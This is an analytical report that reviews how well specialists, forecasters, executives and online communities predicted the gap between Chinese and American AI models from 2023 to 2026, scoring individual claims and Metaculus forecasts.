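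In their 2023 article, Toner, Xiao and Ding described Chinese AI as heavily dependent on reproducing and adjusting foreign research, and concluded that this could make it hard for Chinese companies to lead. The most embarrassing example they gave was a long literature review from the Beijing Academy of AI, published seven months after a similar one from Stanford. A Google researcher found that large sections of the Beijing review were plagiarized from other papers.

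Since then, Chinese laboratories have published methods that others use. According to the introduction to Liang's interview, Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI employee, adopted DeepSeek-V2's training setup for his own models. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, credits Chinese laboratories with architectural and training advances that are now industry standards.

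However, in Luong's main examples, DeepSeek popularized ideas it had not invented. R1 encouraged other developers to use large mixture-of-experts designs and step-by-step reasoning. Luong also incorrectly states that R1 was built on Qwen and Llama, which makes it look more derivative than it was. DeepSeek built R1 on its own V3 and used Qwen and Llama for smaller models that it trained on R1's outputs.

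Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, offered newer examples at AGI-Next. He said a different training algorithm had doubled how much Kimi K2 learned from a given amount of text, and that a design for future models ran six to ten times faster. Yang was promoting his own products, but other laboratories can test his technical claims. DeepSeek's architecture inspired Kimi K2's, so Chinese laboratories now copy both American laboratories and one another.

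Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is a more direct kind of copying. A developer can use it to gain some of that model's abilities without repeating the research behind them. If Chinese models owed most of their quality to distillation, American companies could widen the gap by cutting off access to their models.

In *2028*, Anthropic attributed the small gap partly to distillation, and a House committee accused DeepSeek of stealing from American models. Ding disputed Anthropic's argument in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a 2026 issue of his ChinAI newsletter, but his reply on distillation was thin because it did not address how much Chinese laboratories distill. He recommended an essay on how Anthropic's broad language could hurt American AI, and noted that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of pirating books.

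Some achievements are hard to explain by distillation. Customers of a closed model see its answers but not its internal design, so DeepSeek couldn't have obtained its memory-saving design that way. R1-Zero improved at math through training that rewarded correct answers, not by copying another model's solutions. The text used to train its base model, V3, may well have included some written by American models, though. Distillation probably helps more with writing style and the habits a model needs for long agent tasks. Outsiders can't easily tell how much it contributes, because laboratories rarely disclose all the sources of their training data.

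The argument that Chinese laboratories imitate foreign work therefore partly held up. They followed OpenAI into reasoning models, and none has led on a broad index of test scores. Yao said the core problem China still had to solve might be whether it could lead a new paradigm. But the 2023 article treated dependence on foreign work as a sign of a long lag, and Chinese laboratories followed quickly.

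### Open source

In the Asterisk interview, Ding said that open-source techniques, which let outsiders find problems and add improvements, "aren't available to Chinese companies right now." He probably meant models, and may have been thinking of censorship, which he and the interviewer had just discussed. He can't have meant programming tools, because he went on to say that most Chinese researchers used American open-source ones.

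The remark was doubtful even in June 2023. Meta had released its Llama model early that year, and many Chinese laboratories began by building on it, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. Alibaba started releasing Qwen models that August. Lin recalled at AGI-Next that a colleague had wanted to publish a very small model so that students without many chips could run experiments and graduate on time.

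Open weights later became the norm. ChinaTalk's review of 2025 found that nearly every notable Chinese model that year was open, and that Chinese engineers and executives repeatedly credited DeepSeek's example. Even Baidu, which had kept its models closed, released the weights of some of its best. In September 2025, Qwen overtook Llama as the most-downloaded open model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Luong writes that by March 2026, developers on the site had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen.

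It's less clear that openness made Chinese models better. Luong describes a loop in which cheap open models attract users, whose work leads to improvements that attract more users. Moonshot's use of DeepSeek's ideas fits this description. But developers learn little from users who run their models privately, and American laboratories can read the same papers. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, warned at AGI-Next that success in open source was making people feel good but narrowing the gap less than they imagined.

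Some of the openness was also a response to weakness. *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, a CNN analysis by John Liu, quotes Jenny Xiao, a coauthor of the 2023 article and a partner at the investment firm Leonis Capital, as saying that Chinese companies had "no other choice" because their customers don't pay for software. Liang's reason was different. He said that rivals soon catch up with closed models anyway, and that publishing earns a company respect and attracts good researchers. Ding's claim about open source was wrong whatever the motive.

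### Diffusion

Ding's most developed argument is about diffusion. A general-purpose technology such as electricity makes a country richer only when ordinary businesses adopt it. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he writes that the United States rose before 1914 mainly by spreading machine tools through its industries, and less by dominating the newest inventions. He thinks China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it.

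Much of Ding's evidence concerns cloud computing, which businesses need for many uses of AI. In 2018 more than 85% of American firms used it, over twice the Chinese share, and in 2026 he still put China's adoption rate at half of America's. He also counted the universities with at least one researcher who had published at a top AI conference, and found about 100 in China and 400 in the United States. This suggested that China would have fewer people able to adapt a finished model to a particular job.

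This argument implies nothing about how good the best Chinese model will be, so R1's performance couldn't disprove it. The argument supports Ding's broader view that Americans needn't panic even if China builds an excellent model.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is weak on both sides. In August 2025, China's State Council published its "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy. Its targets for the spread of AI agents and smart devices are more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, according to Gong Ke, a speaker in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* (2026). These are only goals, and a device with an AI feature might count toward them even if its owner never uses the feature. Deepika Giri of the market research firm IDC told CNN that Chinese industry was adopting AI extremely rapidly, but CNN's article gives no adoption rate.

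People also cite the popularity of Chinese models abroad. CNN reports that Chinese open models' share of use on OpenRouter rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to a peak of nearly 30% in 2025. Price helps to explain this. Luong notes that in January 2026, Kimi K2.5 had the same score as GPT-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index and cost a quarter as much. But OpenRouter serves developers around the world, and when Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service, a Chinese model is spreading AI through the American economy.

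Spending figures give Ding some indirect support. Luong cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google made at least $350 billion in capital investments in 2025, while China's main cloud providers spent less than $40 billion. Bank of America's estimate for China was $98 billion. By either estimate, Chinese companies were adding far less capacity to run AI for customers than American ones. That could slow diffusion, but the cause would be the shortage of computing power that Heim cited rather than the shortage of skills that Ding emphasized.

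Cloud computing may also be a poor guide to AI. Ding noted that mobile payments spread quickly in China because consumers needed no special skills to use them. Using a chatbot on a phone is similar, but running a factory with AI is more like adopting cloud computing. A fair test of Ding's claim would require asking businesses in both countries the same questions about their use of AI. Neither Ding's figures nor Beijing's targets provide that comparison, so there is not enough evidence to judge his claim.

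### Chinese developers as witnesses

Several of the estimates specialists relied on came from people who build or sell Chinese AI. These people know things outsiders don't, but they have reasons to exaggerate or understate.

Jiang (2023), in *How quickly are China’s ChatGPT-style services catching up with Microsoft-backed OpenAI?*, reported one expert giving the same estimate of "two or three years" that Toner, Xiao and Ding heard in 2023. But industry opinion varied. Three days before the Foreign Affairs article appeared, Liu Xiaojie (2023), in *China-Made LLMs Lag Far Behind ChatGPT, Industry Sources Say*, reported that Chinese models were one to two generations behind OpenAI. In the same article, Qiu Xipeng, who led work on a model at Fudan University, said they wouldn't match ChatGPT as productivity tools for months. His estimate is only a minimum, but it sounds much less pessimistic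 than two or three years. People who gave the same number may also have been repeating one another, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

Joe Tsai gave his estimate that China was "possibly two years behind" on a podcast published by Norway's sovereign wealth fund on April 3, 2024. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Alibaba co-founder and Chair* (2024) discloses that the fund owned almost 2% of Alibaba, a stake worth $3.5 billion. The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, reported the remark in *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development 'by two years'* (Le, 2024).

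Tsai may have had something to gain by telling a large shareholder that his industry was two years behind, although it looks like an admission against interest. He blamed American chip controls for part of the trouble, and shareholders forgive an outside cause more easily than poor management. Alibaba had given the same reason five months earlier, when it canceled the spin-off of its cloud business.

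Tsai's estimate of the lag was too high. By April 2024 a Chinese model had roughly matched the model behind the original ChatGPT, released in November 2022, but none had matched GPT-4, released in March 2023. The lag was therefore about 13 to 17 months.

Lin and Tang both spoke at AGI-Next, which Tsinghua University and Zhipu hosted. The moderator asked how likely it was that the leading AI company in three to five years would be Chinese. In ChinaTalk's translation of a transcript published by Cyber Zen Heart, a Chinese technology account, Lin answered "20%" and called that very optimistic. CNN quoted him as saying "Below 20 percent."

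eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) attributed a chance of less than 20% to researchers from several companies. But Lin was the one who gave that figure, and Yao had just called the probability "actually quite high." A reader of the news coverage could easily have missed how much the panel disagreed. The period that Lin was asked about doesn't begin to end until January 2029.

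Tang's warning was about the present. He said that the gap might still be widening, because American companies kept most of their models closed. In eWeek's version, he referred to American models that the public hadn't seen at all. He was right about 2025 even without counting unreleased models, because the lag on the ECI doubled that year. Anthropic's private use of Mythos Preview from February 2026 also showed that he was right to worry about unreleased models. But the gap between released models had shrunk by July, partly because of new models from Tang's company, so anyone who took his warning as a forecast for 2026 would have been wrong.

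Zhipu had just raised $560 million by listing its shares in Hong Kong, which gave its founder a reason to sound confident. But he also wanted the government to help researchers spend more time on innovation, and a warning about falling behind would strengthen that request. The moderator, Li Guangmi, ended the panel by calling for more capital and computing power for Chinese AI. Lin had a similar interest in describing how little computing power his team had left for research.

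The audience also affects how far a speaker's assessment can be trusted. Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation* translates a discussion on Chinese state television, excerpts of which Alibaba's cloud business published on January 27. In it, the entrepreneur Wang Qian said that most people now considered China comparable to the United States in frontier research and concentration of talent, though still behind in chips and computing power. State television is an awkward place to dwell on national weakness, though Wang may have been sincere. Tang and Lin were speaking mainly to colleagues. Lin's pessimism is more believable because he remarked that one wasn't supposed to pour cold water on such an occasion.

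| Who and when | Original outlet | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese researchers, by June 2023 | Conversations with Toner, Xiao and Ding | China was "at least two or three years behind" | Partly held |
| Joe Tsai, April 2024 | Norwegian sovereign wealth fund's podcast | China was "possibly two years behind" | Partly held |
| Justin Lin, January 2026 | Panel at AGI-Next | The chance of a Chinese company leading in three to five years was 20% or less | Not yet due |
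| Tang Jie, January 2026 | Speech at AGI-Next | The gap might still be widening | Held for 2025 |
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | V4 technical report | DeepSeek trailed by three to six months | Partly held |

The researchers of 2023 and Tsai overstated the lag when describing Chinese AI in general, whereas DeepSeek, describing a model it had just released, gave a shorter lag than the eight months CAISI measured. In 2023 the Chinese company iFlytek likewise promised that its own model would surpass ChatGPT in Chinese by October. Yan Junjie of MiniMax, who gave his new model 50 out of 100, is an exception. With so few cases the pattern may be a coincidence, but it fits the incentives, because complaints about the whole industry can bring in money and chips, while complaints about a company's own new product mostly drive customers away.

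## Probability forecasts and the record of non-specialists

China specialists made several mistakes, but those mistakes are weak evidence against the value of their expertise unless other people did better. The ideal comparison would use probability forecasts that both groups made on the same questions in 2023 and 2024, but nobody collected them, and most specialists wrote "likely" or "unlikely" instead of giving odds. The nearest substitutes are a forecasting website, a forum for people who worry about AI, and the public statements of technology executives and advocates of racing.

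### Metaculus on Chinese laboratories

Metaculus is a website where anyone can estimate the probability of future events, and it combines the estimates into a community forecast. This report treats its forecasters as non-specialists because they need no knowledge of China, though a few specialists may well have taken part.

The Metaculus question *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) opened on May 30, 2023, the same week Foreign Affairs published the article that described China as "years, not months" behind. The 136 forecasters put the chance at 83%, and Metaculus resolved the question as yes on May 28, 2024, 19 months before the deadline.

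The bar for "frontier lab" seems to have been fairly low, so this is a less clear win over the skeptics than it looks. Metaculus opened the question on the same day as *When will a Chinese AI Lab train a model* (2023), which was about a model trained with at least 2.1 trillion trillion operations, roughly a tenth of GPT-4's total. It also resolved the two questions on the same day. A laboratory therefore probably counted as "frontier" once it had trained a model with about that much computation, however good the model was.

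In Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (2024), a question from the following January, 37 forecasters gave odds of 81%, and the site resolved it as yes after five weeks, in February 2024. No Chinese model matched GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) until that May, so "frontier" can't have meant level with the best American model. Someone could have given high odds on both questions and still believed, without contradiction, that China was more than a year behind.

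The forecast on the question about training was very good, though only 14 people contributed to it. The median date was July 3, 2024, five weeks later than the actual resolution. The middle half of the distribution ran from February 29 to November 5, and forecasters gave only a 1.5% chance that it would take until 2026. Most of them probably chose their dates by early 2024, since they were unlikely to put a quarter of the probability before February 29 if that date had already passed without a result.

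The forecast also covered only the computing power used to train models, which doesn't determine how well they perform. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3.3 trillion trillion operations, 16% of GPT-4's total by the same estimate, yet V3 beat the original GPT-4o on most tests. A forecaster who knew exactly how much computing power Chinese laboratories would use could still have badly underestimated their models.

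The crowd's score suggests that it gave high odds for most of the year, rather than raising them to 83% late. Metaculus gives a "baseline score" of 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*) for a forecast of *p* on an event that happens, which is 0 points for 50% and 73 points for 83%. It averages the points over the time a question was planned to stay open, counting any time after an early resolution as zero. This question ran for 364 of its planned 946 days, so a constant 83% would have earned about 28 points. The crowd earned 25.5, which corresponds to average odds of about 79%. The odds may have moved up and down, but they can't have been low for most of the year.

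### Scoring a probability

The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The 83% forecast scores (0.83 − 1)² = 0.029. It would have scored 0.83² = 0.689 if China had produced no frontier laboratory. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens.

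Because the difference is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 83% and says so can expect an average score of 0.83 × 0.029 + 0.17 × 0.689, or about 0.14. If the same forecaster claimed 100%, the score would be 0 (perfect) 83% of the time and 1 (the worst possible) 17% of the time, for an average of 0.17.

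| Question | Odds | Outcome by early December 2026 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI laboratory in China before 2026 | 83% | Yes, May 2024 | 0.029 |
| Frontier Chinese model before 2027 | 81% | Yes, February 2024 | 0.036 |
| Chinese frontier model trained mainly on Chinese chips before 2027 | 71% | Open | 0.084 if yes, 0.504 if no |
| Chinese model with an ECI score of 160 or more by March 2027 | 73% | Open | 0.073 if yes, 0.533 if no |

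Two good scores are weak evidence of skill, especially since the resolved questions overlap so much. A forecaster who had recklessly said 99% on both would have scored even better.

The table can't include the specialists' forecasts because their scores would depend on what probabilities a reader assigned to their words. For example, Lennart Heim, who is also not a China specialist, wrote that China would "likely" match American models in 2025. His score would be 0.36 if "likely" means 60% and 0.64 if it means 80%.

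The question about chips comes from Metaculus' *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained* (2024), which applies only if a Chinese company trains a frontier model. Metaculus showed a probability of 54% when 22 people had answered and 71% when 27 had. The number of forecasters normally only grows, so the 71% figure is probably the later one.

Meituan's LongCat-2.0 seems to settle the question as yes. Huawei probably designed its chips, and most people would call them Chinese AI chips even though they may contain foreign-made parts. If Metaculus resolves the question that way, 27 amateurs will have done better on this point than the DeepSeek staff who reportedly considered Huawei's software years from being a viable alternative.

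### Sentinel and the race to match Fable 5

Sentinel, a group of forecasters that watches for global catastrophes, made a more demanding forecast in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot announced Kimi-K3. It gave a 73% chance, with a range of 65% to 80%, that a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Fable 5 by March 2027. It defined that level as a score of 160 or more on the ECI, so the forecast concerns capability directly.

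In April, the group had forecast when an open-source model would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The average date was December 15, 2026, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. A reader asked whether the forecasters had since become more pessimistic. Nuño Sempere, who leads Sentinel, thought the two forecasts were fairly consistent, since Mythos Preview and Fable 5 were at a similar level. The reader then noticed that an average date is roughly a 50% forecast, so the date for a 73% forecast would naturally be a few months later. Neither of them mentioned that a closed Chinese model would count for the July forecast but not the April one.

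Kimi-K3 did not reach the threshold. Even the top of Epoch AI's 90% interval for it is just below 160. Moonshot conceded on its Kimi website that the model trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

Moonshot then released Kimi-K3.1 Pro in October. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives it 55 points and fourth place on the firm's own index, which uses different tests from the ECI and isn't comparable with it. According to scaling01, Moonshot's scores had been rising by almost 14 ECI points a year. At that rate, a model three months newer than Kimi-K3 would score just under 161, so K3.1 Pro may already score high enough for Sentinel's question. But this is extrapolated from one company's past releases, and the question requires a measured score.

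The trend for Chinese models as a group also makes 73% look reasonable. scaling01's line reaches 161 on March 7, 2027, with a 90% band from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027, so it must pass 160 some weeks earlier. thezvi observed in *On Kimi K3* that Kimi-K3's preliminary score was exactly on the Chinese trend line, and Epoch's later score was almost two points higher. Sempere thought the trend would reach the threshold by default, but his main doubt was whether Chinese companies could get enough chips to continue it.

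Executives argued about the same date. According to PulseAugur's *Elon Musk's Fable 5 timeline for Chinese AI challenged by Z.ai CEO*, Musk expected Chinese models to reach Fable 5's level by the first quarter of 2027. Tang Jie of Zhipu, now also called Z.ai, replied that it would not take that long. Tang had some support from scaling01's projections for individual companies, which put Moonshot at 161 on December 23 and Zhipu at the same level on December 31. But Tang's own company was in that race, and in January, when describing the Chinese industry as a whole, he had warned that the gap might be growing.

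Musk, Sentinel and scaling01 all forecast roughly the same quarter. Their agreement is less impressive because anyone could extrapolate from published scores by mid-2026, so all three may have used the same data.

### The AI safety community's predictions

In 2025 a member of LessWrong, a forum popular with people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, accused the community of getting China wrong and never admitting it. The member had collected old statements by well-known writers and forum users, and thought they showed a pattern of underestimating China's technical ability and its commitment to AI. Many people had argued for pausing AI development on the assumption that only Western laboratories mattered. The member wrote that they should reconsider this strategy if the assumption was false.

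Several people replied that the quotations mostly weren't about capability. One statement was about whether the Chinese Communist Party would prefer narrow AI systems that it could control. In another, a journalist said that a congressional commission's report contained no evidence for one commissioner's claim to Reuters that China was racing to build AGI. Both statements concern intent or evidence of it. DeepSeek's success couldn't refute either one, because a Chinese company can build an excellent language model without the government racing toward AGI or even believing in it.

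The reply is fair for those quotations but doesn't cover every quotation. A 2023 post claimed that China had neither the resources nor the interest to compete with the United States on AGI. Interest is a matter of intent, but the claim about resources was about capability. Chinese companies did have far fewer chips, as the post's defenders pointed out, yet by early 2025 they were only months behind. The claim about resources failed if competing means staying that close, but it hasn't been tested if competing means building AGI first.

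A podcast guest had said, also in 2023, that non-Western countries posed no appreciable risk. When criticized, the guest said the remark had described the situation at the time, and compared the criticism to mocking someone who had correctly said in 2006 that there was no recession. That defense is reasonable if the remark was only an estimate of the present, but weaker if the guest used it to argue that the risk would stay low. The quotation is too short to show which. The claim is also too vague to score, because "appreciable risk" mixes capability with intent.

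The best prediction in the discussion came from a commenter who wrote, before V3 appeared, that Chinese science avoided daring leaps but could do world-class follow-up work once it had a clear target. R1 fits that description closely. The commenter also saw no interest or investment in an AI race, and the journalist who had shared the comment admitted that this part had held up less well.

Another member pointed out that almost nobody had heard of DeepSeek before V3. Predicting rapid Chinese progress would have meant saying that an unknown laboratory would do something great at an unknown time, and careful forecasters dislike claims that vague. But ChinaTalk had named DeepSeek a month before V3 came out.

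The accuser also claimed that China had caught up and was by some measures in the lead. This was true of some individual tests but false of general capability, since no Chinese model matched the best American one on the ECI in 2025. The accuser, who had demanded that others update their beliefs, had therefore overestimated China's progress. The list of quotations also does not measure the community's accuracy, because its author looked for mistakes and included only a few names under good predictions.

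A year later, a member noted in *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* that Kimi-K2.6, from April 2026, scored 54 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point more than Claude Opus 4.6 from February. That suggested a gap of less than two months, excluding Mythos Preview. A reply put the true gap at about six months, because Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally since February, while Moonshot had probably released its model within weeks of finishing it. That estimate was closer to the ECI, on which Kimi-K2.6 was five to six and a half months behind, but the reasoning was less convincing because unreleased models have little effect on the backward-looking gap.

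### People who wanted America to race

Advocates of racing China to build advanced AI had an interest in portraying it as strong, because a distant rival would weaken their case for urgency. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known case for an all-out American effort, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. He thought American laboratories were ahead but warned against complacency. He argued that China could build more power plants and data centers than the United States, and could steal the algorithms and model weights it lacked because American laboratories guarded them poorly.

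His warning was broadly sound, but he never said how large the gap would be, so later measurements could not contradict him. His reasoning also fit the next two years poorly. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips and published its own designs, and it came close to the frontier without a huge cluster or any known theft of weights. Distillation most closely resembles the copying he feared, but how much it contributed is still disputed.

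In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said that the United States was probably two or three years ahead of China in AI. On ABC's *This Week* that December, he said he used to think the lead was a couple of years, but that China had caught up remarkably in the previous six months, and he mentioned DeepSeek. At the time, DeepSeek had not yet released V3 or the full R1 and had shown only a preview of its reasoning model.

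Schmidt's first figure was too high, like those of Toner, Xiao and Ding a year earlier and Joe Tsai that April. His second overstated how far China had caught up, because China was still about four months behind even after R1, but he noticed the change before most people. He also publicly admitted that he had been wrong, nine months before Toner did.

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four coauthors published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Its forecast of the gap between them was very accurate for one made more than a year ahead. The story put DeepCent about six months behind in mid-2026 because of a chip shortage. In July 2026, the best real Chinese model was about five months behind on the ECI, and the US government's testers put Zhipu's June model six months behind.

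The authors needed little special insight into China to choose that number. R1 was already about six months behind in the spring of 2025, so they could have reached the same number by assuming that nothing would change. Their more unusual predictions about China are that the government will concentrate companies and chips at one enormous guarded site, which is a prediction about policy, and that China will steal an American model in early 2027, a date that hasn't arrived yet.

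Anthropic's *2028* gives a conditional forecast for the same decade, in which Washington either tightens its chip rules and keeps its lead or does nothing and Chinese companies catch up. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule against renting chips abroad has already made the second future, as described, less likely. If China catches up anyway, Anthropic could still argue that the rule came too late or left too many loopholes.

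State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that a Chinese laboratory will overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard, such as Arena or Artificial Analysis. Read loosely, the prediction came true when Kimi-K3 ranked first on Arena for building web pages. Kimi-K3 was only third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the prediction had not yet come true on a stricter reading.

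| Who and when | Capability claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong post, 2023 | China lacked the resources to compete on AGI | Failed, if competing means staying within months |
| Schmidt, May 2024 | The United States was two or three years ahead | Partly held |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | China could become competitive by building and stealing | Too vague to score |
| LessWrong commenter, before V3 | China was capable of world-class follow-up work | Held |
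| Schmidt, December 2024 | China had caught up | Partly held |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | China would be about six months behind in mid-2026 | Held |
| LessWrong accuser, 2025 | China had caught up or taken the lead | Failed, for general capability |
| LessWrong member, spring 2026 | The gap was under two months | Partly held |
| Musk, mid-2026 | Chinese models would match Fable 5 by the first quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |
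| Tang, mid-2026 | They would do so sooner | Not yet due |

### Whether specialists did any better

Specialists and non-specialists are hard to tell apart in how well they estimated the size of the gap. In 2023 and early 2024, both specialists and executives put it at two or three years, when the best evidence points to little more than one. After R1, people in both groups said the gap had almost vanished, including the specialists Graylin and Triolo and the LessWrong accuser, who is presumably not a specialist. Others in both groups gave sensible estimates of around half a year, as Recorded Future's analysts and *AI 2027* did. Both groups seem to have reacted to the news more than they anticipated it.

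Specialists may have known better which company to watch. ChinaTalk and Ding both singled out DeepSeek in the autumn of 2024, weeks before Schmidt mentioned it on television. On chips, the non-specialists Heim and Allen made better forecasts than the Commerce Department, but specialists made too few to compare.

Both groups also need to beat a simple baseline, the assumption that the gap will stay the same. Someone who looked at R1 in May 2025, saw a lag of about six months and predicted no change would have been off by two months that December and by one month the following July. Heim's forecast of parity was much less accurate, as was any forecast that still put the lag at years. The baseline would have failed badly before R1, however, when the lag fell from 14 months to four in less than a year. Predicting that fall would have taken skill, and neither group has a clear, dated forecast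 of it.

The record contains far too few cases to rank specialists against non-specialists. Suppose specialists had made ten independent forecasts and got eight right, while non-specialists had made ten and got five right. If the groups were equally skilled, luck alone would still produce a difference at least that large about 35% of the time. The real record is weaker evidence than this hypothetical one because the forecasts were about different things, many came from people reading the same indexes, and several of the verdicts depend on how generously one reads a sentence.
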